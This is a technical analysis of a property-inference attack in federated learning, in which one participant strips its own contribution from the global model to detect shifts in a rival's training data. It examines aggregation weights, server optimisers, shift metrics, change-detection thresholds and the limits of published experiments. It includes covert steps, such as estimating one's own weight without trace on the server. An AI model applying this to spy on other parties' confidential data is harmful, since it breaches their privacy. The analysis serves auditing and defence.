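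A rough calculation shows how much subtracting one's own upload helps in detecting a change in participant B's data. Suppose the uploads of all $N$ participants vary randomly from round to round by the same amount, independently of each other, and B's data then shift. Subtraction makes the effect of the shift $N/(N-1)$ times as large, but it also magnifies the others' random variation. The ratio of effect to noise therefore grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, an improvement of 41% for two participants, 12% for five and 5% for ten.

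Subtracting its own contribution helps A more when A's own data change. A also swaps in new batches and introduces new products, and without the subtraction it could mistake its own swap for a rival's.

The others' average still carries some of A's influence, because the others start from a global model that includes A's previous upload. In the previous section's bowl-shaped example, B moves 63% of the way to its own best value in 100 steps, so the starting point still has a weight of 37% in B's upload. With two equal participants, half of that starting point came from A, so about 18% of any change in A's upload appears in B's upload one round later. A knows when it swapped its own data, so it can interpret the following round with caution.

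It is unclear how much subtraction helps in practice. Brunner and Montuoro present it as optional but use it in all their federated experiments, and they report no comparison with and without it. Their tests of sensitivity all had two participants, so subtraction gave the attacker the other party's exact model. An auditor can't use their results to judge how well an attacker would do with the global model without subtraction.

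Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, measured how subtraction affects a related attack. They studied networks without a server, in which participants send their models directly to their neighbours. The attacker tried to tell which images a neighbour had trained on, using either the model that neighbour sent or the same model after subtracting an estimate of what everyone else had contributed to it. While the participants' models still differed greatly, the estimate was poor and subtraction weakened the attack. As the models became more similar, the estimate improved and the attack abruptly became stronger. Once all the models were identical, subtraction made no difference.

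Their attacker had to estimate the contribution it subtracted, whereas A knows its own upload exactly. A is instead uncertain about its weight in the average and what the server did with the uploads.

### Unknown weights

According to Brunner and Montuoro, the attacker only needs to know the number of participants. That was true in their experiments, where all participants had datasets of the same size. In general, A needs $w$.

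They ran their experiments on Flower, a widely used open-source framework. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025), the server weights each model by a number called "num-examples", which the participant reports with its upload. Flower Labs' documentation for version 1.31, released in June 2026, still gives this as the default, though an operator can choose another quantity. At the start of each round, the server sends out the model and a set of settings that includes the round number. The other participants' example counts stay on the server unless the operator shares them.

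Other frameworks may weight participants differently. The aggregator that NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.aggregators package* describes as a frequent default uses each participant's number of local training iterations, and the operator can also set weights by hand. If everyone uses the same batch size and number of passes, the number of iterations is nearly proportional to the number of examples. But if B makes the same number of passes as A with batches half as large, each of B's examples counts about twice as much as each of A's, and A needs to know this to remove its own contribution correctly.

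A participant may need to know only its approximate weight to remove its own contribution. Under plain FedAvg, an OpenFold3 partner with 6,000 examples, knowing that the other four had 4,000 to 8,000 each, could work out that its weight was between 16% and 27%. If it assumed 20%, its estimate of the others' average would be off by less than a tenth of the distance between its own upload and the others' true average.

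A can also estimate its weight from the models, at least in principle. It trains twice from $\theta_{r-1}$ with different random batch orders, uploads one copy, $a_r$, and keeps the other, $a_r'$. The difference $d = a_r - a_r'$ is a random pattern that only A knows. The others' training has nothing to do with this pattern, so whatever trace of it appears in the global model must come from A's upload, scaled down by $w$:

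$$w \approx \frac{d\cdot(\theta_r - \theta_{r-1})}{d\cdot(a_r - \theta_{r-1})} .$$

The dot means multiplying two lists of weights entry by entry and adding up the products. A single estimate is noisy because the others' updates may line up with $d$ by chance. If A's weight is constant, A can average the estimates over many rounds. A breaks no rule by doing this, and the extra training run leaves no trace on the server. Keeping dataset sizes confidential therefore doesn't reliably prevent A from subtracting its own contribution.

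### Dropouts

Flower Labs' server leaves failed replies out of the average and computes the weights from the rest. It can also pick a random subset of participants for each round, though by default it uses all of them. Failed replies and random selection can each change A's share of the average from one round to the next.

If C's upload fails in the equal-sized example, the server averages 0.50 and 0.62 and sends out 0.56. A still assumes three participants and computes 0.59. The correct value is 0.62, which is B's upload alone.

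The others' average really has fallen from 0.68 to 0.62, although neither B's data nor C's have changed. Even if A calculates this average correctly, it could easily mistake the drop for a shift in their data. To rule that out, A needs to know who took part in each round. Flower's server logs the number of results and failures, but the code that builds each round's message doesn't include them. In a cross-silo federation, A might well learn of an outage from a status call or the operator's dashboard.

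### Server momentum and adaptive optimisers

The formula also assumes that the server sends out the average itself. With server momentum, it adds part of the previous rounds' movement. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavgm* (2025), the server computes

$$m_r = \beta\,m_{r-1} + (\theta_{r-1} - \bar\theta_r), \qquad \theta_r = \theta_{r-1} - s\,m_r ,$$

where $\bar\theta_r$ is the plain average of the uploads, $\beta$ the momentum factor and $s$ the server's learning rate. If A knows both settings and has three successive global models, it can undo this:

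$$\bar\theta_r = \theta_{r-1} - \frac{(\theta_{r-1} - \theta_r) - \beta\,(\theta_{r-2} - \theta_{r-1})}{s} .$$

It then subtracts its own upload from $\bar\theta_r$ as usual.

Suppose the weight went from 0.59 to 0.60 in the previous round, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 1. The uploads still average 0.62, but the server sends out 0.629. Without correcting for momentum, A would extract 0.6935 rather than 0.68. With the correction, A first recovers the average of 0.62 and then extracts 0.68.

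Unlike the version in the previous section, Flower's needs no division by $1-\beta$, so A has to know which version its server runs. Flower's defaults, $\beta = 0$ and $s = 1$, give plain FedAvg.

Adaptive server optimisers are harder to reverse. Vector Institute's *The FedOpt Family of Aggregation Strategies* describes three, FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi, which adapt ordinary training optimisers for use on the server. FedAdam applies Adam's rescaling to the average movement of each round. An attacker who knows every setting and has saved every model since the start can reconstruct the server's running averages round by round, which leaves one equation with one unknown for each weight in each round.

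The equation can have two solutions. At common settings (0.9 for the average and 0.99 for the squares), if a weight has moved by the same amount for many rounds, a movement 4 times as large as usual leads to the same step as one about 34 times as large. A would pick the smaller movement, which is probably the correct one.

Precision is a bigger problem, because where the optimiser compresses a wide range of movements into nearly the same step, a tiny rounding error in $\theta_r$ becomes a large error in the recovered average. An attacker who joined late also has to guess the running averages. The influence of a bad guess fades under FedAdam, but not in the same way under FedAdagrad, which adds up all past squares.

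If A can't reverse the optimiser, it can still compare the global models themselves.

### Median and trimmed mean

Some servers replace the average with a statistic that one bad upload can't distort much. Flower Labs lists strategies for both the median and the trimmed mean, which the server computes separately for each weight.

The median of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74 is 0.62, the same as the mean, so A's formula happens to give the correct average for the others, 0.68. If C uploads 0.90 instead, the mean rises to 0.673 and the others' average to 0.76. The median stays at 0.62, so A still computes 0.68 and can't detect the change in C's upload from this weight.

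However, the median can reveal another participant's exact upload when the average would not. A uploaded 0.50 and received 0.62, so with three participants it knows that one of the others uploaded exactly 0.62 and the other uploaded at least that much. A doesn't know which of them uploaded 0.62, and it may not be the same participant for every weight. With two participants, the median is usually defined as the mean of the two uploads, so A can calculate B's upload exactly.

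The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedtrimmedavg* (2025), the server by default cuts a fifth of the values at each end, rounded down to a whole number. With fewer than five participants, it therefore cuts nothing and takes a plain mean that ignores dataset sizes. This makes it easier for A to remove its own contribution, because it only has to know $N$. An operator who switched a four-party federation to this setting to hide individual contributions would instead make them easier to infer.

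With five participants, the server drops the highest and lowest values. A would have to know, for each weight, whether the server dropped A's own value. If it did, A received the mean of three other participants' values and should subtract nothing. If it didn't, A can subtract its own third and get the mean of two others.

InferGuard, from *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks* (Xu, Yin et al., 2024), creates a similar difficulty. The server computes the median update, discards every update too far from it and averages the rest with equal weights. To subtract its own update correctly, A would need to know how many updates survived and whether its own was one of them. The server might also discard B's update in the round when B's data shift, although a subtle shift would probably not move the update far enough from the median.

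Companies may not want to use these methods. Brunner and Montuoro object that the methods slow training and treat participants unequally, which could conflict with a contract that promises everyone comparable results.

### Compression and noise

Participants sometimes compress their uploads to save bandwidth, for example by sending only the largest changes. A then has to subtract the value the server used for A. If A's change from 0.60 to 0.50 was too small to send, that value is still 0.60. A recovers the average of the others' compressed uploads. If the compression involves random choices, A must save the version it sent, because running the compression again would give a different one.

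If the server compresses the global model before sending it back, however, A can't undo the rounding. A 16-bit number near 0.62 can be off by up to 0.00024, and removing A's own contribution multiplies that error by $1/(1-w)$. With two equal participants, it doubles to about 0.0005. That may be tolerable early in training, but late in training the model's weights may change by less than that in a round.

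Noise that the server adds to the average grows by the same factor, and A can't remove it without knowing the random numbers. If the participants add noise to their own uploads, A knows its own noise and can subtract it along with the rest of its upload. *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020) analyzes this case for a system in which participants also hide their uploads behind random masks that cancel in the sum. If all participants but one pool what they know, they recover the remaining party's weights plus that party's noise, and they can't separate the two. In a two-party federation, A can do this alone. The masks cancel and A can subtract its own upload exactly, so only B's noise keeps A from learning B's exact model.

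## Measuring change between rounds and deciding whether it is a shift

After removing its own contribution, A can compare the others' average weights, internal representations and approximate gradients from round to round. Each of these is a long list of numbers, so A has to reduce the change in it to a single number and then decide whether that number is unusual.

Brunner and Montuoro use three shift metrics from earlier research for the first step. Applying each metric to each kind of list gives A nine series of numbers to watch.

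### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $\|u\|$, the length of $u$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its approximate gradients in three successive rounds are (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). Each has length 5. The first two have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and the last two have a similarity of (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.28. The similarity falls because the second weight moves the other way in the third round, as it might if B had just begun training on shifted data.

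If the next gradient is (4, −3) again, the similarity returns to 1. B's data still differ from what they were before the change, but comparing successive rounds shows the change only once.

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so A would miss a shift that doubled the gradient's length without changing its direction. The metric is also insensitive when applied to weights, because successive models are nearly identical. If the list of weights has length 10 and a round moves it by 0.1 at right angles, the similarity is 0.99995. If a shift doubles the movement, the similarity is still 0.9998. This may partly explain why weights reacted less than representations and gradients in Brunner and Montuoro's single-model test.

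Brunner and Montuoro took the metric from a method by Sattler, Müller and Samek, which groups participants whose gradient updates point in similar directions. The method isn't the perfect match for their problem that they consider it to be, because it compares separate participants who start from the same model in the same round, whereas A compares averages from different rounds, which start from different models. They also mention that the method does badly on subtle shifts, which are the ones A is looking for.

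### Procrustes distance

Brunner and Montuoro's second metric is

$$\text{procrustes}(u,v)=\sqrt{\text{trace}(X^{\top}X)},\qquad X=u-v .$$

The distance between two gradients is the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the example, the first two gradients are 1.41 apart and the last two are 6 apart.

The usual Procrustes distance has an extra step. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, define it for two tables of outputs, $U$ and $V$, with a row for each unit and a column for each record. After centring the tables and scaling them to the same overall size, they look for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings one as close as possible to the other:

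$$d^2=\min_{R}\ \|V-RU\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to } R^{\top}R=I .$$

The alignment is useful when the networks started from different random weights, because they may have learned the same thing but store it in different units. If two networks differ only in that units 1 and 2 are swapped, the plain distance between them is large even though the aligned distance is zero.

Successive rounds of one federation hardly have this problem, because all copies start from the same global model. Unit 17 in the new model normally still does roughly what unit 17 did in the old one. Alignment could even hide a shift. If B's new data rotated a layer's outputs, the aligned distance would be zero, although the rotated outputs could lead to different predictions. *ReSi*, a 2024 benchmark of similarity measures, lists a milder variant that only allows reordering the units. For weights or gradients stored as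 a single vector, allowing rotation would make the metric nearly useless, because rotation can turn any vector into any other with the same Euclidean norm. All three gradients in the example have norm 5, so the aligned distances between them are all zero.

The plain distance therefore makes sense here, but the evidence for choosing it is weaker than it looks. Brunner and Montuoro picked Procrustes because it had done well in Ding and colleagues' comparison. Ding and colleagues progressively removed information from a language model's last layer and checked when each measure showed a bigger difference than it did between two separately trained models. Procrustes reached that point when the layer's accuracy on a test task had fallen from 80% to about 70%, while centered kernel alignment, a popular alternative, reached it only at 63%. But they tested the aligned version of Procrustes, and mostly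 on differences between separately trained networks or between layers.

It is also unclear exactly what Brunner and Montuoro computed. They say their Procrustes distance ranges from 0 to 1, but the formula they print has no upper limit. A version that scales both tables and then chooses the best relative size stays between 0 and 1, so their code may include steps missing from the formula. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both versions.

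### Central moment discrepancy

Central moment discrepancy (CMD) compares distributions. For each unit, A collects the outputs for all its test records and computes their mean, their variance, and the averages of the third, fourth and fifth powers of their deviations from the mean. These higher moments describe how lopsided the outputs are and how extreme their largest deviations are. If $\mathbb{E}(U)$ is the list of means and $C_k(U)$ the list of $k$-th central moments, then

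$$\text{CMD}(U,V)=\|\mathbb{E}(U)-\mathbb{E}(V)\|+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\|C_k(U)-C_k(V)\| .$$

Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, designed the metric to make a network process two different datasets alike, such as reviews of books and reviews of kitchen appliances. Reviews in one set have no counterparts in the other, so CMD compares the sets as a whole. A runs the same records through every model, so A can compare the outputs record by record. If a unit's outputs for two records change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2, the plain distance is 0.85, but CMD is zero because it ignores which record produced which output.

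CMD also treats each unit separately. Two units that always respond to the same records can have the same moments as two that never do, so A could miss a change in how units' responses are related.

Zellinger and colleagues assume that outputs stay within a fixed range and divide the $k$-th term by the $k$-th power of the range's width. Brunner and Montuoro leave out this division, and the units in their hidden layers have no maximum output. If all outputs double, the mean term doubles but the fifth-moment term becomes 32 times as large. A few units with large outputs can therefore dominate the result.

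It is less obvious how to apply CMD to weights or gradients, since each round has only one list and no set of records to average over. The simplest reading of Brunner and Montuoro's formula treats all the entries of the list as one sample. CMD then compares which values occur in the two lists, regardless of position.

| Change in the approximate gradient | Cosine similarity | Plain distance | Distance after rotation | CMD |
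|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) to (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) to (4, −3) | 0.28 | 6 | 0 | 165 |
| (4, 3) to (8, 6) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.2 |

(The rotation column leaves out the usual scaling, which would also make the last value zero.) The fourth moment accounts for 150 of the 165. Despite these oddities, CMD on approximate gradients worked well on one of Brunner and Montuoro's datasets.

### Extrapolating the trend

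None of these numbers means much by itself, because the distance between successive models shrinks as training converges, even if nobody's data change. A has to look for an interruption in that trend.

Brunner and Montuoro fit a straight line to the values from the preceding rounds and extend it by one round. If the last four distances were 0.50, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38, the line predicts 0.34. If A then observes 0.47, the departure from the prediction is 0.13. The same observation is only 0.09 above the previous value and 0.03 above the average of the last four.

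A straight line is a crude forecast, though, because training tends to slow down gradually, which makes the trend a curve. Suppose the distance falls by a fifth every round, from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256. The next ordinary value is 0.205, but a line fitted to the last four predicts 0.166, so A would see a departure of about 0.04 without any shift. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the distances would remove the error in this case.

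Brunner and Montuoro used the departures to check whether a metric reacts more strongly than the validation loss. They measured both in the round where they had introduced the shift and set no threshold for raising an alarm. Their comparison shows which series contains a signal, but not how often an attacker who didn't know when the shift happened would pick the wrong round.

### When is a departure large enough?

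To judge whether a departure of 0.13 from the line is unusual, A needs to know how much the series normally varies. A departure of that size stands out if ordinary rounds stay within 0.01 of the line, but not if they are often off by 0.1.

Economists use a standard version of this test. Nielsen and Whitby (2012), in *A Joint Chow Test for Structural Instability*, describe how to fit a model to all earlier observations, forecast the next one, and divide the forecast error by its expected size. For a straight line through $m$ equally spaced rounds, with ordinary variation $s$ around the line, the expected size (the standard deviation of the forecast error) is

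$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)(m+2)}{m(m-1)}} .$$

The standard error for predicting the next round's value is larger than the residual standard deviation $s$ because the fitted line is uncertain. It is 1.58 times $s$ when the line is fitted to four rounds, and 1.21 times $s$ when it is fitted to ten.

Suppose the distances are a little less regular than before: 0.51, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.37. The line predicts 0.33, and the formula gives an expected error of 0.02. An observed value of 0.47 is 0.14 too high, or seven times the expected error. This is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because A estimated the ordinary variation from the same four points used to fit the line, and four points can lie close to a line by chance. Taking this into account, a departure at least this large has a 2% chance of occurring without any change. If A had fitted the line to ten rounds and found the same ratio,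 the chance would be about 0.01%.

A longer baseline therefore helps a lot, provided the trend stays linear throughout. But a longer baseline isn't always available. For example, Brunner and Montuoro's runs on handwritten digits had only ten rounds before the shift.

A can also set a threshold during a quiet period. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci do this in *Explainable Federated Learning* for a server that monitors its participants for drift. The server scores each round by how far the participants' losses differ from those in recent rounds. It first collects these scores for a number of rounds without raising alarms, then sets the threshold at their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. A doesn't receive the others' losses, but it can use the same procedure on its own nine series.

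A standard deviation estimated from a short quiet period will be too low about half the time, which makes the threshold too low and causes extra false alarms. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, gives an example with 100 observations from the quiet period. The limit had to rise from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations to give a 90% chance of staying within the intended false-alarm rate. A would usually have far fewer than 100 quiet rounds.

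The right threshold also depends on how the noise is distributed. Nielsen and Whitby simulated series of 50 observations without any change and searched each for its largest forecast error, using a test meant to give a false alarm in 5% of series. With normally distributed noise, the test gave a false alarm in 2.5% of series. With noise that produced extreme values more often (a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom), the rate was 20%, and it rose to 60% in series of 200 observations. Nobody has shown that the noise in A's shift metrics is normal, so A can't simply look up a threshold in a table.

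### CUSUM, a test that adds up small departures

A change may also be too small to cross the threshold in any single round but persist for many. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard test for this. A divides each departure by its ordinary size to get $z_r$, and then computes

$$S_r=\max(0,\ S_{r-1}+z_r-k),\qquad S_0=0 .$$

The cumulative sum $S_r$ raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ in each round keeps the sum near zero when there is no shift, and the floor at zero stops a long quiet period from pushing the sum so low that it delays detection of a later change. Common settings are $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. A second sum with the sign of $z_r$ reversed detects decreases.

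Suppose the standardised departures are 0.3, −0.8, 0.5, 1.9, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.4. None of them reaches 3, a common threshold for a single observation. The CUSUM stays at zero for three rounds and then rises to 1.4, 3.1, 4.2 and 5.1, which triggers the alarm.

A manufacturer probably already has software for this. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), an international standard, describes CUSUM for monitoring production quality.

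The textbook chapter compares CUSUM with a plain threshold of three standard deviations. The table shows the average number of observations each test needs to raise an alarm if the level changes once and stays changed.

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Plain threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

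CUSUM is much better at finding small, lasting changes. But as the gradient example showed, comparing successive rounds can turn a lasting change in B's data into a single spike. A spike of four standard deviations crosses the plain threshold, but it raises a CUSUM that starts at zero to only 3.5, and the CUSUM then falls again. A single spike has to exceed 5.5 standard deviations to set off the CUSUM alarm.

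The plain threshold, formally called a Shewhart chart, is therefore the better choice for an abrupt shift. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, this test has the highest chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. CUSUM is useful when a shift enters the global model gradually, for example because the server uses momentum or B's optimiser still carries averages from the old data. A can run both tests on the same series, but this produces more false alarms.

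A could also use a comparison that makes the signal last longer. *STAR-FL* (2026) describes a server that looks for manipulated uploads by predicting each participant's next update from a weighted average of its past updates, then measuring the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual updates. A could do the same with the others' approximate gradients. The average contains less batch noise than the previous gradient alone and takes several rounds to catch up with a shift, so the similarity would stay low for longer.

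The fitted line has a similar weakness to the round-by-round comparison. If A keeps refitting it, values from after the shift enter the baseline and pull the line towards them. Jagtani and colleagues avoid this by freezing the reference period as soon as a score crosses the threshold.

Two of their other safeguards would make A miss shifts. Their server raises an alarm only after several high scores in a row, which would discard a one-round spike. It also requires the loss to have risen at the start of such a streak, while A is looking for shifts that don't change the loss. On six datasets, their method averaged 0.97 on a scale that combines missed shifts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for CUSUM on the overall loss. Those scores come from a server that sees every participant's loss, so A should expect to do worse.

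Any threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a change of a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. CUSUM took 60 observations to detect it. Halving the threshold would have made detection faster, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112. A federation that runs for 20 or 100 rounds doesn't give A much time to accumulate this kind of evidence.

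### False alarms with a real cause

Besides random noise, false alarms can come from abrupt changes in the global model that aren't caused by a shift in another participant's data. A better threshold won't remove these alarms, because the change is real and A is wrong only about its cause.

| Cause | What A sees | How A can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable early training | Large changes over many rounds, usually rising or falling gradually | Wait until the series settles |
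| Change in the learning rate | Distances between models jump to a new level; directions change less | Look at the training schedule |
| A participant joins or leaves | A spike; if someone misses one round, a second spike when they return | Ask who took part |
| A's new training data | A change in A's own upload, and a weaker echo in the others' average one round later | Look at its own log |
| A's new test records | A jump in the representations but not in the weights or gradients | Run the old records through the new model |
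| B's ordinary data swap | A spike, perhaps at regular intervals | Compare it with earlier swaps |

In one of Brunner and Montuoro's experiments, the model took a number of rounds to settle on stable internal representations. These early changes were gradual, while the shift caused an abrupt spike, so Brunner and Montuoro suggest using this difference to tell them apart. This works for a shift that enters the model all at once.

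A cut in the learning rate is fairly easy to recognise if everyone follows the same schedule, because distances fall, whereas a shift would normally make them rise. But A can't rule out that B has changed its own learning rate without telling anyone.

A change is harder to interpret when a new participant joins. *SLVR* (2025) gives the example of a federation of hospitals that admits new members from another region, where the patients differ. The combined training data have changed, even though no single hospital's data have. A can't tell from its metrics whether the change came from the new members or from a shift in an existing member's data.

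The most troublesome false alarm comes from an ordinary swap, in which new records from the same distribution replace B's old ones, because it happens just when a shift could first appear. Brunner and Montuoro assume that such a swap has no conspicuous effect, which is reasonable for the share of defects. If B has 6,000 records and a steady defect rate of 2%, it expects 120 defective parts per batch, and the actual number will usually be within about 20 of that. If the rate doubled to 4%, the expected number would be 240.

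New records could change B's gradients even if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. By the time B swaps, its model may have trained on the old batch dozens of times and partly memorised it. The model will then fit the new records less well, which could make the gradients larger or change their direction for a round. Brunner and Montuoro don't describe a control run in which a participant swaps in fresh, unshifted records, so some of the spike they measured may come from the swap itself. That would also fit their observation that mild shifts sometimes caused larger departures than severe ones.

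This changes the baseline A should use. If B swaps every ten rounds, A learns little from a spike in round 51 if there were similar spikes in rounds 11, 21, 31 and 41. A has to check whether the latest spike is larger than the earlier ones, and it has only four to compare it with.

A can get more examples by simulating the training. It can split its own records among several imaginary participants, run FedAvg on its own computers, and replace one participant's data with either an unshifted or a shifted batch. This shows A roughly how large a spike each kind of batch causes, and it requires only computing time. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely A's data resembles B's.

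### The cost of trying everything

With three kinds of lists, three metrics and 100 rounds, A can run 900 tests. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, A will get nine false alarms on average, even if no one's data change. If B's data shift once and A detects the shift, only about one alarm in ten is real.

The average of nine holds even though the tests aren't independent. All nine series come from the same few models, so false alarms will tend to cluster in the same rounds. A participant's dropout could trigger all nine at once, so A can't treat agreement among the series as confirmation of a shift by itself.

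The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. Jagtani and colleagues do this across rounds. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 900 tests below 5%, A has to run each test at a level of 0.0056%. If the noise is normal and A knows its size, the threshold rises from 2.6 standard deviations, for a 1% test, to 4.0. For one series over 100 rounds, the threshold would be 3.5.

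That increase is moderate, but it becomes impractically large when the baseline is short. For a line fitted to only four rounds, the corrected threshold is 134 times the expected forecast error. In the earlier example, the distance would have had to jump from 0.37 to about 3 to exceed it.

Choosing the best series afterwards has the same effect as running all the tests. Brunner and Montuoro found that the best combination of metric and list varied from dataset to dataset, and their sensitivity graphs show a different one for each, so an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to use. Looking at each layer separately, as they also did in their single-model test, would multiply the number of tests again.

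A can avoid most of this problem by deciding beforehand what to test. It could choose one combination by rehearsing on its own data, then test only the rounds in which it has reason to expect a change. If B swaps its data once a month and the trade press expects a new component in spring, A needs to test only three rounds. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm from noise, the chance of at least one false alarm in the three rounds is about 3%.

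## What experiments have found

Brunner and Montuoro tested the attack described so far, in which A compares successive models without knowing what kind of change to expect. Other researchers gave the attacker more information or control, such as labelled examples of the change, individual participants' uploads, or the ability to interfere with the training. Their attackers learned more, but A could carry out only some of these attacks.

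### A single model

Brunner and Montuoro first tested a single model without federation, because other participants dilute the effect of a shift. In this test, mentioned at the start, they used images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and raised the share of even digits from about half to 80% partway through training. They trained the network three times and plotted the average and spread of each metric. The shift was visible in all nine pairings of a metric with weights, representations or gradients, but it was least visible in the weights.

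They also computed the cosine similarity for each layer separately. Later layers generally reacted more than earlier ones, probably because early layers detect strokes and edges, which even and odd digits share, while the last layer uses these to classify the digit. But using single layers had no overall advantage over using the whole network, so A would gain little by searching them.

The shift replaced about 2,000 odd digits with even ones, or 30% of the data, which is large compared with the shift at manufacturer B. If B has 6,000 records and its defect rate rises from 2% to 4%, defective parts replace only 120 sound ones, or 2% of the data.

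The number of changed labels isn't all that matters, though. A network of this kind usually adds a constant, called a bias, to its score for each class. The average gradient for the bias of class $c$ is

$$\bar p_c - \pi_c ,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data and $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to that class. If the model recognises nearly every digit, its predictions follow the data. With 80% even digits it predicts an even digit about 80% of the time, and the difference stays close to zero. B's process data, however, are only weak evidence of a defect. A model trained at a defect rate of 2% may still predict about 2% on average after the rate has doubled, which leaves a gradient of −0.02 until the model adjusts. A label shift of a given size therefore pushes harder on a model that can't predict the labels well, so the digit test isn't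 simply an easier version of B's case.

### Two participants

In the main experiment, an attacker trained with one other participant, whose labels shifted partway through while its number of examples stayed the same. Brunner and Montuoro repeated this with increasingly severe shifts on three datasets.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Handwritten digits | Small pictures of clothing | Personal records, used to predict income |
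| Weights in the network | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 3,600 |
| Examples per participant | 6,700 | 6,700 | 3,900 |
| Rounds in total | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Round of the shift | 11 | 21 | 51 |
| Pairing in the published graph | Gradients with CMD | Gradients with cosine similarity | Representations with CMD |
| Subtle shifts visible in the validation loss | No | No | To some extent |
| Larger departure for a more severe shift | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes, roughly in proportion |

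On the two image datasets, only severe shifts noticeably affected the validation loss, but even fairly subtle ones disturbed the gradients' trend. This is the main evidence that A could detect a change that ordinary monitoring misses.

A simple calculation suggests why the loss would be less sensitive to small shifts than the model's weights. If the global model minimizes A's loss and B's shift then moves one weight by a small amount $\delta$, A's loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With $h = 1$, a movement of 0.02 raises the loss by 0.0002, while a movement ten times as large raises it by 0.02, a hundred times as much. Comparing the models directly is therefore most useful for small shifts. In practice the global model won't exactly minimize A's loss, so the loss can also change in direct proportion to $\delta$, and on Census it did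 respond to subtle shifts.

On the two image datasets, the attacker could infer little about the size of the shift from the size of the departure, because mild shifts sometimes produced larger departures than severe ones. On Census, the departure in the representations grew steadily with the severity of the shift. The reason is unclear because Census differed from the image datasets in several ways. Its network was far smaller, its labels were harder to predict, and its model had 50 rounds to stabilize before the shift.

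### Weaknesses of the design

Brunner and Montuoro report no false-alarm rate, and three runs are too few to estimate one. A method that gave no false alarms in three runs could still give one in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. The sensitivity graphs show only the mean of the three runs, so a reader can't see whether one unusual run produced a large departure.

The comparison with the validation loss is unclear. A pairing counts as more sensitive than the loss if its departure from the trend is larger, but no conversion to a common scale is described. Suppose CMD departs from its trend by 5 when it ordinarily varies by 4, and the loss departs by 0.02 when it ordinarily varies by 0.005. CMD's departure is 250 times as large, but the loss gives better evidence of a shift because its departure is 4 times its ordinary variation, compared with 1.25 times for CMD. A fair comparison would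 divide each departure by the ordinary variation of its own series.

The pairing for each dataset appears to have been chosen after the results were known. None of the three best-performing pairings uses the weights or the Procrustes distance, so an attacker who had chosen either in advance might have done worse than the graphs suggest.

Both participants started with randomly drawn shares of the same dataset. Rival manufacturers' data would differ from the beginning, and their local copies of the model would drift further apart in each round, which would probably increase the ordinary variation. The networks were small by current standards, and Brunner and Montuoro list larger networks as an open question.

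A more informative test would fix one pairing beforehand and run the federation perhaps a hundred times with a shifted batch and a hundred times with an ordinary one. It could then measure how many shifts the attacker finds at a given false-alarm rate.

### Recognising a change from labelled examples

An attacker who knows which property to look for can train a classifier to detect it, as in the photograph experiments by Melis and colleagues mentioned earlier. In each round, their attacker computes gradients from its own photographs with and without the property, and uses them to train a classifier made of 50 decision trees that vote. The attacker then applies the classifier to the other participant's update to estimate the probability that the property was present in the data behind it.

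In one set of timing experiments, two participants exchanged gradients after every batch. One test used PIPA, a collection of photographs from public albums. The shared model learned to tell whether a picture showed a young adult, while the attacker tried to infer whether the people in the picture were of the same gender. Batches with this property appeared only between steps 500 and 1,500 of 2,500, and the output of the attacker's classifier visibly rose when they began and fell when they stopped.

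A second experiment used FaceScrub, a collection of face pictures, and a shared model that predicted gender. One person's pictures appeared during steps 0 to 500 and again from 1,500 to 2,000. Another person's appeared from 500 to 1,000 and from 2,000 to 2,500. The attacker's classifiers for these two people each gave their highest scores when that person's pictures were present, while a classifier for a third person, who never appeared, gave very low scores throughout.

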